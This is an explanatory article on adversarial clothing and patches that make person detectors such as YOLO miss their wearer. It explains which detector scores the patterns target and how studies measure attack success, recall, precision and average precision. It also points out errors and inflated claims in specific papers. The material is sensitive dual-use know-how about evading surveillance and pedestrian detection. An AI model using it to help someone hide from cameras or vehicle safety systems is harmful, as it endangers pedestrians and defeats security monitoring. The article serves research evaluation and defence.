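# Adversarial clothing against person detectors: how attacks are measured in digital simulation and in physical trials

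## Person detectors, adversarial clothing and the two kinds of test

Adversarial clothing carries a printed pattern computed to make a person detector miss the wearer. A person detector is a model that draws boxes around the people in an image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Security cameras and driver-assistance systems use such models. Since 2019, researchers have published these patterns, at first on cardboard and later on shirts, dresses and whole outfits, and have reported how often each one works. Their figures come from digital tests, in which software adds the pattern to an image, and physical tests, in which a camera photographs a real object that carries the pattern.

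### One image through a detector

Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, described the first YOLO detector, whose steps are easy to follow. Software scales the image to 448 by 448 pixels, and a neural network processes it in a single pass. The network treats the image as a grid of 7 by 7 cells and outputs two candidate boxes for each cell, 98 in all. Every candidate comes with four numbers for its position and size and a fifth that later papers call the objectness score: an estimate of whether the box holds any object at all, and how well it fits. Each cell also gets a set of class scores, one for each kind of object that the network has learned (person, dog, bus and so on). Multiplying the two gives the confidence score that the box holds a person:

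$$\text{confidence(person)} = \text{objectness} \times \text{class score(person)}$$

Most candidate boxes cover background and score low. The detector discards every box below the confidence threshold, which its operator chooses. Several boxes on the same person usually remain, and removing the extras requires a measure of how much two boxes overlap.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the correct box around a person is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, or 20,000 pixels in area, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A shift of 50 pixels lowers it to 0.33. A box that covers exactly the upper half of the correct box has an IoU of 0.5.

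The removal step is called non-maximum suppression. As *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes it, the algorithm moves the box with the highest score to the final list, deletes every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats the procedure on the boxes that are left. When two people stand close together, this can delete the correct box for one of them, so a detector sometimes misses a person in ordinary clothes.

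The table shows four candidates from an invented photograph of one person beside a lamp post. The confidence threshold is 0.4 and the IoU limit is 0.5. The last two columns are for the same photograph with an effective pattern on the person's shirt.

| Candidate | Objectness | Class score (person) | Confidence | IoU with A | Objectness, pattern worn | Confidence, pattern worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
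| A (person) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | – | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| B (person, shifted) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| C (person, shifted) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| D (lamp post) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Without the pattern, the threshold removes D, non-maximum suppression removes B and C, and the detector outputs box A. With the pattern, all four candidates fall below 0.4 and the detector outputs nothing. The network still produces a box in the right place with a score of 0.33, so at a threshold of 0.3 the person in the same photograph would count as detected. Thresholds in published tests differ by more than this. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, the 2019 paper that began the subject, used 0.4; *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) used 0.7; and *DisPatch* (2025), a paper on defending detectors against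 patches, used 0.9 for its filmed trials.

Newer detectors rearrange these steps. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced YOLO26, which by default outputs at most 300 boxes and needs no non-maximum suppression. The detector keeps an optional branch of the older kind, with 8,400 candidates, each with class scores and four coordinates but no separate objectness score. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN use one network to propose regions and another to classify them. Detectors built on transformers, a different network design, output a fixed-size set of boxes directly. Jocher and colleagues write that most detectors built on convolutional networks, the most common type, still depend on non-maximum suppression. All these designs score their boxes, and a user still has to choose a cut-off.

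### What the pattern does to the scores

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) compared patterns aimed at different scores of YOLOv2, an early successor to YOLO. They pasted each pattern onto the people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs and measured recall, the share of people the detector finds.

| Pasted pattern | Recall at threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|
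| None | 100% |
| Random noise (control) | 87.14% |
| Aimed at the class score | 77.58% |
| Aimed at objectness and class score together | 39.31% |
| Aimed at objectness | 26.46% |

The figure for clean photographs is 100% by construction, because Thys and colleagues used the boxes that YOLOv2 itself drew on them as ground truth. The noise row is more informative because it shows that covering part of the body with a meaningless square lowered the figure by about 13 points. The best pattern lowered it by another 61. Patterns aimed at the class score lowered it much less. They tended to make YOLOv2 label the person as some other class. One pattern that worked partly through this score came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 classified it as one.

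A pattern can also make the detector draw boxes where there is no person. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports this for one of the rival designs tested. Such a garment both hides its wearer and produces false boxes, but a score that counts only missed persons leaves out the false boxes.

### Patch and texture, white-box and black-box

An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern that covers part of a garment, while an adversarial texture covers the whole garment and so shows from every side. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) explain that when the wearer turns, the camera captures only a strip of the patch, distorted by the curve of the body, and the patch can become much less effective. Repeating the patch across the cloth helps only partly, because the camera then captures fragments of several copies.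 They therefore designed a texture in which any local piece is meant to work on its own.

Wang and colleagues used rendered people and the detector YOLOv5 to measure how much coverage matters. The 2019 pattern had an attack success rate (the share of cases in which the detector fails) of 12.6% as a single patch and 62.1% when repeated over the whole outfit. Covering the outfit with a random, unoptimised camouflage gave 12.8%, so area alone explains little of the gain. The single patch did no better than the random camouflage, although the same design had cut recall to about a quarter in its own digital test, which used a different detector and different images.

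In the general literature, the terms white-box and black-box describe an attacker's knowledge. *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision*, a survey by Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), defines a white-box attacker as one with full access to the model's structure and parameters, and a black-box attacker as one who can only submit inputs and look at the predictions. Clothing studies mostly use the terms more narrowly. A white-box test uses the same detector the pattern was computed on, and a black-box test uses a different one to see whether the effect carries over.

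Attacks transfer unevenly between detectors. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors. A texture they computed on YOLOv8 had success rates of 75.8% on YOLOv5, 63.2% on YOLO26 and 97.2% on FCOS, another one-stage detector. They chose these three as examples of good transfer, and the FCOS rate needs to be compared with how often FCOS misses the same figure in plain clothes. Someone who walks past a camera seldom knows which model it uses, so black-box results are usually a better guide to how an attack would perform against a camera in use.

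### From cardboard to whole outfits

For their physical test, Thys and colleagues filmed a person holding a patch of about 40 by 40 cm, mounted on cardboard, in front of the body. They wrote that the patch seemed to work "quite well" and that holding it in the right position mattered, but they gave no counts.

A shirt, unlike cardboard, deforms as its wearer moves. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, first posted in 2019) modelled this deformation and reported success rates of 74% in digital tests and 57% in physical tests against YOLOv2. The cardboard design reached 18% when printed on a T-shirt. These results established that the effect was possible, but against a detector many versions older than the ones in current papers.

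Later designs covered whole garments. In 2022, Hu and colleagues had T-shirts, skirts and dresses made from cloth printed with their adversarial texture, and in 2023 a design called AdvCaT made the texture resemble ordinary camouflage. *AdvReal* (2025) tested clothing against a newer detector, YOLOv12, and reported an average physical success rate of 70.13% for its own pattern and 19.70% for the 2022 texture. The team that developed the newer pattern made this comparison and had a strong incentive to tune its own pattern best. Even so, the result suggests that a success rate from 2022 should not be assumed to hold for a 2025 detector.

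Some researchers have instead tried to make the detector harder to fool. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a Faster R-CNN on deliberately disturbed images. The detector kept an average precision (a summary of detection quality from 0 to 100%) of 60.2% against the 2022 texture and 56.4% against AdvCaT.

Work from 2026 covers more detectors and more kinds of camera. Wang and colleagues included YOLOv13 and YOLO26 among their ten models and tested clothing made with their texture indoors and outdoors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* applied the method to infrared cameras. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) attacked detectors that combine an ordinary image with a thermal one. Research on patches also continues. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian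 Detection Models* (2026) tested one on seven detectors.

### Why researchers run both kinds of test

A digital test is easy to enlarge and repeat. Wang and colleagues took 912 street scenes, generated four variants of each (rain, sun, dusk and night), and placed a rendered person in them, which gave 3,648 images. They kept 1,216 of these for testing and also compared the designs at set distances and viewing angles. Software can put every rival pattern on the same figure in the same pose and light, so the images differ only in the pattern. Another laboratory with the same files can repeat the comparison.

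Physical tests are smaller than digital ones. For each garment, Hu and colleagues filmed three people turning slowly in front of a camera, once indoors and once outdoors. They took 32 frames from each of the six videos and labelled all 192 by hand. Wei and colleagues explain that such tests are hard to repeat elsewhere because printers differ, the cut and colour of clothing are difficult to standardise, and nobody can hold outdoor conditions constant. The visible-thermal study of 2026 left two earlier methods out of its physical comparison because they required special materials, such as low-emissivity film, that were hard to obtain.

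Researchers accept the expense of physical trials because pasted and rendered images leave out some real-world effects. A printer shifts the colours, cloth wrinkles, light falls unevenly across the body, and perspective distorts whatever is not facing the lens. *AdvReal* cites earlier work to argue that success in a simple digital simulation does not necessarily carry over to the real world. Researchers therefore usually compare many designs in digital tests, then have the best one made and photograph it, often beside a control garment with a random pattern. In the thermal study, for example, the adversarial clothing had a success rate of 80.11% indoors, the random pattern 26.53% and ordinary clothing 7.12%. Without the two control figures, a reader could not tell how many of the detector's misses would have happened anyway.

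### Surveillance and driving

Papers on adversarial clothing usually cite one of two uses of person detectors as motivation. One is surveillance. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, describes the 2019 patch as targeting cameras that watch high-security zones for trespassers, and Thys and colleagues presented their recall figures as a count of alarms avoided. An intruder appears in many frames and perhaps on several cameras. If a single confident detection raises an alarm, a high average success rate over frames is not enough, because the clothing has to work nearly all the time and from nearly every side.

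The other use is pedestrian detection by vehicles, where the harm from a miss depends on distance and timing. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a trial in which a camera in a moving car filmed a person with an A4 sheet on the chest as the car approached. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, and failed completely when it showed the printed patch. The trial covered only close range, on the grounds that a miss far down the road is unlikely to create a serious risk. A miss too brief to keep an intruder from setting off an alarm could still delay braking if it happened close to the car. An intruder also wants the detector to fail, whereas a pedestrian in the same shirt may be hit if it does.

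## How attack success rate, precision, recall and F1 are calculated

Most papers give a single percentage for each garment, although how much a missed detection matters depends on where and when it happens. They calculate this percentage by counting bounding boxes. *AdvReal* is a convenient guide to the calculation because it states its formulas and prints enough results for readers to check them.

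### Matching boxes to people

The count starts from ground truth, the boxes taken as correct. People draw them by hand, or software copies them from the detector's output on the clean image. The software then compares them with the boxes that the detector draws when the pattern is present, and keeps three counts:

- A true positive (TP) is a detector's box that matches a real person.
- A false positive (FP) is a detector's box that matches nobody. A second box on a person who already has a match usually counts as one too.
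- A false negative (FN) is a real person whom no box matches.

In *AdvReal*, a match needs an IoU and a confidence of at least 0.5 each. True negatives are not counted, because every image has countless places where the detector correctly draws no box. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is therefore not meaningful here.

In a hypothetical test, a detector processes 100 photographs, each showing one person in a patterned shirt. It draws a correct box in 30 of them, a box around only the legs (with an IoU of 0.3) in 20, and no box in the other 50.

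The 30 correct boxes are true positives. Each of the 20 leg boxes is a false positive because its IoU is too low, and the person is also a false negative because no box matches them. The 50 people without a box add only false negatives. So TP = 30, FP = 20 and FN = 20 + 50 = 70.

### The four formulas

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real person, and recall is the share of real persons that the detector finds:

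$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{30}{50} = 60\%$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{30}{100} = 30\%$$

F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers than an ordinary average does (here the ordinary average would be 45%):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{60}{150} = 40\%$$

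The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the detector fails:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_\text{fail}}{N_\text{total}} = \frac{70}{100} = 70\%$$

A low precision, recall or F1 means a strong attack, and so does a high ASR.

The 70% combines two different outcomes, since the detector still reported a person in 20 of the photographs. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, report such outcomes separately. They pasted patches onto photographs of single people and sorted every failure into no box, a box on the patch, or a box somewhere else. YOLO26 failed on 65.3% of all images and drew no box on 62.2%. The larger version of Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a written description of what to look for, failed on 54.9%. It drew no box on 29.9% of all images, a box on the patch in 10.7%, and a box elsewhere in 14.3%.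 ASR is therefore close to the share of people who went undetected for YOLO26, but nearly twice that share for Grounding DINO.

### Why the success rate equals one minus recall

When each image holds exactly one person, ASR and recall carry the same information. The person is either matched, which adds one to TP, or unmatched, which adds one to FN. The number of images is therefore TP + FN, the number of failures is FN, and

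$$\text{ASR} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1 - \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = 1 - \text{recall}$$

*AdvReal* tested seven clothing patterns on rendered people against YOLOv8, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12, and reports ASR and recall in separate tables. The two numbers add up to 100% in all 21 combinations of pattern and detector. For *AdvReal*'s own pattern on YOLOv12, for example, recall is 29.87% and ASR is 70.13%.

The check also shows that a failure in these tables is a person without a matching box. *AdvReal* first describes ASR as covering both false and missed detections, but then defines the failures in its formula as missed detections only. These definitions differ for an image with a correct box on the person and a false box on a tree. If that image counted as a failure, ASR and recall would add up to more than 100% wherever such images occurred, and they never do.

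The abstract of *AdvReal* presents the 70.13% as a result in physical scenarios, but it comes from the paper's comparison of rendered images, so it is a digital result. The abstract compares it with 19.70% for the 2022 texture and 21.65% for T-SEA (a 2023 patch designed to transfer between detectors), which are also digital results.

The percentages fit a set of 462 images, since 138 people found out of 462 is 29.87% and 324 missed is 70.13%. *AdvReal* reports a training set of 462 and a test set of 100. With 100 single-person images, every rate would be a whole number, so the team probably ran this comparison on the training scenes. If so, it tested its own pattern on backgrounds it had used to compute that pattern, an advantage the rival patterns did not have.

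### Why precision is a poor measure of hiding

The formula for precision leaves out people without a box. The table shows the effect in three variations of the example of 100 photographs.

| What the detector draws | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 correct boxes, 20 leg boxes | 30 | 20 | 70 | 60% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30 correct boxes only | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100% | 30% | 46% | 70% |
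| 30 correct boxes, 20 leg boxes, 20 boxes on the background | 30 | 40 | 70 | 43% | 30% | 35% | 70% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | undefined | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the leg boxes vanish, the 20 people are better hidden, but precision rises from 60% to 100%. If the pattern hides everyone completely, precision is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

The YOLOv12 results in *AdvReal* follow the same logic. The percentages in the next table come from the paper, and the three counts follow from them if the test had 462 images. NatPatch is a patch designed to look like a natural picture.

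| Pattern | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage texture of 2023 (AdvCaT) | 458 | 5 | 4 | 98.92% | 99.13% | 0.87% |
| NatPatch | 443 | 4 | 19 | 99.11% | 95.89% | 4.11% |
| T-shirt patch of 2020 | 389 | 4 | 73 | 98.98% | 84.20% | 15.80% |
| Cardboard patch of 2019 | 386 | 5 | 76 | 98.72% | 83.55% | 16.45% |
| Texture of 2022 | 371 | 4 | 91 | 98.93% | 80.30% | 19.70% |
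| T-SEA | 362 | 7 | 100 | 98.10% | 78.35% | 21.65% |
| *AdvReal*'s pattern | 138 | 29 | 324 | 82.63% | 29.87% | 70.13% |

T-SEA hid 100 people and the camouflage texture hid 4, but the detector's precision differs by less than one point between them. Only *AdvReal*'s pattern lowers precision noticeably, because it led YOLOv12 to draw 29 false boxes. On YOLOv8, the same pattern hid slightly fewer people (311 against 324) but produced about 116 false boxes, which lowered precision to 56.55%.

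Precision can also be low when almost nobody is hidden. In another test, *AdvReal* covered the middle of each pattern with a grey square, to imitate an object in front of it, and ran YOLOv2. With NatPatch, the detector still found 96.54% of the people, but its precision was only 62.12%, which corresponds to about 272 false boxes. The results table has no control pattern, so it is unclear whether NatPatch or the street scenes caused the false boxes. Precision is useful for measuring false boxes, which a success rate leaves out.

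### F1, and two misprints

F1 has the same weakness because it is calculated partly from precision. *AdvReal*'s pattern hid more people from YOLOv12 than from YOLOv11 (70.13% against 67.53%). F1 was still slightly higher on YOLOv12 (43.88% against 43.60%) because YOLOv11 drew more false boxes. A higher F1 would normally mean that YOLOv12 resisted the attack better. In a test with one person per image, F1 therefore gives no more information about hiding than recall does.

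F1 is still handy for proofreading, since anyone can recompute it from the printed precision and recall. *AdvReal* prints 27 such triples: 21 for the three newer detectors and six for YOLOv2 with partly covered patterns. In 25 of them the recomputed F1 agrees with the printed one to within 0.01 points. The other two contain errors:

| Result | Printed precision | Printed recall | Printed F1 | Recomputed F1 |
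|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdvReal*'s pattern on YOLOv8 | 56.55% | 32.68% | 70.26% | 41.4% |
| Cardboard patch of 2019 on YOLOv2, partly covered | 73.16% | 60.68% | 60.68% | 66.3% |

The 70.26% on YOLOv8 is the same as T-SEA's F1 in the row above and looks like a copying error. It makes the team's own pattern appear no better than T-SEA by this measure, although the pattern was much stronger.

The row for the cardboard patch lists 60.68% for both recall and F1. Its ASR is 26.84%, so recall should be 73.16%, the number printed under precision. The recall value seems to be in the wrong column. If recall is 73.16% and F1 is 60.68%, precision was about 51.8%, in line with the other older patterns in that test. The printed recall of 60.68% would mean the patch hid 39% of the people instead of 27%.

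Neither error touches the ASR figures, which are the ones that other papers tend to quote.

*AdvReal* also reports the average confidence of the detector's boxes. When the team added its three rendering and training techniques, this average fell from 59.68% to 53.17% while ASR rose from 87.45% to 93.72%. However, if the average includes only boxes above the threshold, it can rise when an attack hides someone. Suppose the detector gives two people scores of 0.90 and 0.55, an average of 0.725. A pattern that lowers the second score to 0.45, below the threshold, removes that box and raises the average to 0.90.

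### Images, persons or frames

As soon as an image holds several people, the result depends on what the researcher counts. Imagine ten photographs of four people each. In three of them the detector finds everyone, in six it misses one person, and in one it misses all four. It has missed 6 + 4 = 10 people out of 40. Three definitions of success, all in use, give very different rates:

| What counts as a success | Calculation | ASR |
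|---|---|---|
| Each missed person | 10 of 40 persons | 25% |
| An image with at least one missed person | 7 of 10 images | 70% |
| An image in which the detector misses everyone | 1 of 10 images | 10% |

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* calculates ASR per person, as 1 − TP / (number of ground-truth boxes), so ASR equals one minus recall however many people an image contains. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a detector during its training), uses a measure called global disappearance, which counts an image as a success only if the detector finds none of the objects in it.

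*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* introduced the practical attack success rate (PASR) for driving, where overlooking one pedestrian is enough to cause an accident. PASR is the share of images in which the detector misses at least one person. Its rule for a miss is stricter than ASR's, since no box may touch the person at all. If PASR were counted over persons, it could therefore never exceed ASR. But a random pattern tested on Faster R-CNN scored a PASR of 23.07% and an ASR of 17.04%. PASR was higher because it counts images, and in a crowd the detector is more likely to miss at least one person than to miss any given person. If the detector missed each of four people independently with a probability of 25%, it would miss at least one of them in 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of the images.

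Physical tests usually count video frames. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) filmed three people in each condition and took 36 frames from each video, for a total of 108 frames per condition. The attack succeeds in a frame if the detector's confidence or its IoU is below 0.5. With one person in view, the attack success rate is again one minus recall.

Neighbouring frames resemble each other, however, so 108 frames provide far less evidence than 108 independent trials would. A garment that works in every frame on two of the three people and never on the third scores 72 out of 108, or 66.7%, the same as one that works two thirds of the time on all three. Hu and colleagues' 192 frames of three people have the same limitation.

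### People whom the detector would have missed anyway

The example has so far assumed that the detector finds everyone in plain clothes. Suppose instead that it finds only 90 of the 100, a clean recall of 90%, and that the 30 people it finds with the pattern are all among those 90. The pattern then hid 60 people, and the detector missed the remaining 10 without its help. A researcher can report this in three ways:

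- The raw rate counts everyone: 70 of 100, or 70%.
- The conditional rate leaves out the people missed on the clean image: 60 of 90, or 66.7%.
- The gain subtracts the clean miss rate from the raw rate: 70 − 10 = 60 points.

With m for the share of people missed without the pattern, the conditional rate is

$$\text{ASR}_\text{conditional} = \frac{\text{ASR} - m}{1 - m} = \frac{0.70 - 0.10}{0.90} = 66.7\%$$

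The formula holds as long as the pattern never makes the detector find someone it had missed before.

Some papers report the conditional rate without calling it that. The 2019 cardboard study and Cheng and colleagues' digital tests use the detector's own output on the clean images as ground truth, so people missed in those images are not counted. The example would be reported as 66.7% under this method and as 70% with hand-drawn boxes.

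Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested patches on traffic signs and other objects from many viewpoints, some so awkward that the detector failed even without a patch. They therefore subtract the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it, and report the difference as "attack gain".

Liang and colleagues argue that subtracting the control's miss rate can understate an attack when that rate is high. If a plain grey square on the chest makes the detector miss 40 of 100 people and the adversarial pattern makes it miss 70, subtraction gives a gain of 30 points. But the pattern hid half of the 60 people the detector could still find under the grey square. Liang and colleagues therefore score a patch only on images where the model still finds the person under a grey patch of the same size. This excludes people the model misses on the clean image and those whom any covering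 would have hidden.

The drawback is that every model ends up with its own set of test images. Liang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which return a box in response to a written request. One of them, MiniCPM-V 4.6, located about 510 of 999 pedestrians in clean street scenes but only 366 under the grey patch. Its conditional rate of 9.6% on those scenes covers only those 366 easier images. The conditional rate measures how often the pattern hid people who would otherwise have been found. The raw rate is the right measure of a camera's total failure rate, because an intruder benefits from every miss, whatever the cause.

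In many clothing tests, excluding people the detector already misses in ordinary clothing changes the attack success rate very little. In *AdvReal*'s comparison, YOLOv12 missed 3.90% of the people in plain grey. If it also missed all of those people when they wore the adversarial pattern, the conditional rate, which excludes them, is about 69%, compared with 70.13% when everyone is counted. The difference grows with distance, darkness and awkward poses, because the detector then misses more people whatever they are wearing.

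### Average precision

All the measures so far depend on one confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) combines many. The software lowers the threshold step by step, notes precision P and recall R at each step, and computes the area under the curve of P against R:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_i (R_{i+1} - R_i)\,P_{i+1}$$

(*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* prints this sum with an extra factor of 1/(n − 1) in front, where n appears to be the number of points on the curve. With that factor, the result would no longer be the area the paper describes.) Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over several classes or IoU thresholds. If "person" is the only class and there is one IoU threshold, AP and mAP are the same.

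For the 100 photographs, AP depends on scores that the other measures ignore. Suppose first that the 30 correct boxes all score above 0.8 and the 20 leg boxes between 0.5 and 0.8. At a threshold of 0.8, recall is 30% and precision 100%. At 0.5, recall is still 30% and precision has dropped to 60%. Recall has gained nothing in the second step, so AP = 0.30 × 1.00 = 30%. Now swap the scores, so that the leg boxes come first. At 0.8 there are no correct boxes, and at 0.5 recall is 30% with a precision of 60%, which gives AP = 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. ASR is 70% both times. (A finer series of thresholds would change these values somewhat.)

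AP can also include boxes that an operator would never see because their confidence is below the working threshold. In the first order of scores, suppose the detector also had correct boxes for 40 of the undetected people, with confidence between 0.05 and 0.5. If the software counts boxes down to 0.05, recall rises to 70%, precision is 70/90 = 78%, and AP is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.78 = 61%. At the working threshold of 0.5, 70 of the 100 people are still undetected.

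Papers also define AP differently. Cheng and colleagues require an IoU of 0.5. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) averages AP for the person class over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* also uses several IoU thresholds. The higher-order study places its patch on people with a probability of one half, so even a patch that hid every wearer would leave about half of the people for the detector to find, and AP would stay well above zero.

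### Why AP and success rates cannot be subtracted

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* lists the measures used for nine earlier attacks, of which eight were measured with mAP and four with ASR. According to the paper, mAP is the usual choice for digital tests, and several studies add ASR only for physical ones. mAP suits digital tests because they mostly run on public photo collections with many people per image and boxes already drawn, and AP is the standard score for a detector on such collections. AP also doesn't require the researcher to choose a confidence threshold. A physical trial typically has one known person in view, so the obvious thing to count is the frames in which the detector missed that person.

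*AdvReal* is an exception because it reports ASR for its digital tests as well. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is another, because it reports AP for 30 kinds of printed patch photographed in 540 frames.

Although AP and ASR are both percentages, 100 − AP can differ greatly from ASR, so it is not a reliable digital success rate to compare with a physical ASR. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* shows this difference by reporting mAP and ASR for the same patches on the same images. The first two rows below are averages over eight image collections, and the last two are averages over seven detectors on one collection.

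| Patch and test | mAP | 100 − mAP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, tested on YOLOv3 | 87.61% | 12.39% | 12.09% |
| T-SEA computed on YOLOv2, tested on YOLOv3 | 32.22% | 67.78% | 52.28% |
| T-SEA computed on YOLOv4, tested on other detectors | 24.57% | 75.43% | 41.42% |
| The paper's own patch, computed on YOLOv4, same test | 22.44% | 77.56% | 54.59% |

The shortcut happens to work for the random pattern, but it overstates the success rate of the effective patches by 16 to 34 percentage points. According to the paper, this is because a patch often breaks one good box into several poor ones, which count as false positives and lower precision. In the example with low-scoring candidates, the shortcut understates the success rate, giving 39% (100 − 61) when the ASR is 70%.

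ASR and mAP can rank the same patches differently. For patches computed on a small version of YOLOv4 and tested on photographs from the COCO collection, T-SEA was the stronger attack by mAP because its score was lower (45.52%, against 49.96% for the other patch), but it was the weaker one by ASR (44.71% against 46.32%).

Digital and physical results from the same paper are hard to compare when both the scores and the images differ. Cheng and colleagues report an AP of 17.75% for their patch in the simplest digital test, an average AP of 34.10% over tests with simulated distortions, and an ASR of 80.14% for the printed poster. Subtracting each AP from 100 gives a digital "success rate" of 82% or 66%, so the poster would seem to have either lost two percentage points in the physical test or gained 14. To measure a real change, researchers have to use the same score, thresholds and rule for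 counting a miss in both tests.

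## When a person counts as undetected

A person counts as undetected when no predicted box fits them closely enough with high enough confidence. Researchers set both thresholds, and these settings can change a result more than the choice of pattern does. *AdvReal* tested its pattern at several thresholds for overlap (IoU) against Faster R-CNN, the detector used to compute the pattern. The attack success rate was 6.71% at an IoU threshold of 0.1, 43.94% at 0.3 and 99.57% at 0.5.

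### How well a box has to fit

The table shows the attack success rates on Faster R-CNN for six of the ten patterns in that test. White, grey and random noise are controls.

| Required IoU | *AdvReal*'s pattern | T-SEA | Texture of 2022 | White | Grey | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.71% | 0.22% | 2.38% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.22% |
| 0.3 | 43.94% | 0.43% | 3.68% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
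| 0.5 | 99.57% | 67.10% | 13.64% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.43% |
| 0.7 | 99.78% | 89.18% | 41.56% | 2.16% | 1.30% | 2.38% |
| 0.9 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 98.05% | 53.90% | 68.18% | 62.77% |

The percentages again fit a set of 462 images. The team's own pattern succeeded in 460 of them at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but in only 31 at 0.1. In the other 429 successes, Faster R-CNN still drew a box that overlapped the person with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. Such a box might lie inside the correct one and cover a tenth to half of its area, or it might enclose the person but have two to ten times the correct area. About 93% of the successes at the usual threshold were cases where the detector drew a badly fitting box. *AdvReal* nevertheless concludes that its pattern can achieve "nearly complete suppression of detection outputs" on any type of detector.

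T-SEA is an even clearer case, succeeding in 310 images at a threshold of 0.5 but only two at 0.3, the same number as random noise.

The effect was weaker on YOLOv2. *AdvReal*'s pattern succeeded in 401 images at a threshold of 0.5 and in 208 at 0.1, so in about half of the successes at 0.5, the person had no box that counted as a detection even at 0.1.

At an IoU threshold of 0.9, success rates no longer measure how well an attack works. White, grey and noise patterns "succeed" in 54 to 68% of images on Faster R-CNN and 71 to 81% on YOLOv2. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide, a box of the same size shifted 6 pixels sideways has an IoU of 0.89 and counts as a miss. Detectors often make errors this large on people in plain clothes.

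The table's rates for the 2022 texture and three other older patterns on Faster R-CNN at a threshold of 0.5 exactly match those in the paper's black-box comparison, so the team probably reused versions computed on another detector. These patterns' rates show the effect of changing the threshold, but they do not give a fair ranking. The table also shows the rate for random noise on YOLOv2 falling from 0.22% at a threshold of 0.1 to zero at 0.3, although raising the threshold can only add missed detections on the same images. The team may have rendered new images for each threshold, in which case the count of 429 is approximate.

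*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) gave an early definition of the success rate for attacks that make objects vanish: the share of objects detected in the clean image that no detected box covers after the attack. It let researchers preset how much overlap counts as covering an object. Most clothing studies have used a threshold of 0.5.

*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), the paper that introduced AdvCaT, traces this habit to test photographs with several people in them. A high threshold there keeps a box on one person from counting as a detection of a neighbour. With a single rendered person in view that danger is small, and the paper argues that 0.5 overestimates the attack, because a box that fits badly is still strong evidence that the detector found someone. Its own comparison on Faster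 R-CNN shows how much this matters:

| Pattern | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage (control) | 1.02% | 1.02% | 1.04% | 1.10% |
| Cardboard patch of 2019, repeated | 69.33% | 72.27% | 75.80% | 85.97% |
| Texture of 2022 | 1.44% | 21.73% | 87.05% | 99.98% |
| AdvCaT | 95.18% | 99.21% | 99.40% | 99.52% |

The 2022 texture is marginally ahead of AdvCaT at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.1 it falls far behind AdvCaT and even behind the 2019 patch. The team used 0.1 for the rest of the paper, arguing that 0.01 would let in noise.

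The IoU threshold does not always matter this much. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) compared five clothing patterns on YOLOv3, and most rates hardly changed with the threshold. The 2022 texture's rate was 76.9% at a threshold of 0.01 and 82.3% at 0.5. On YOLOv3, this texture mostly lowered the scores of all boxes on the person, which left few badly fitting boxes for the threshold to reclassify.

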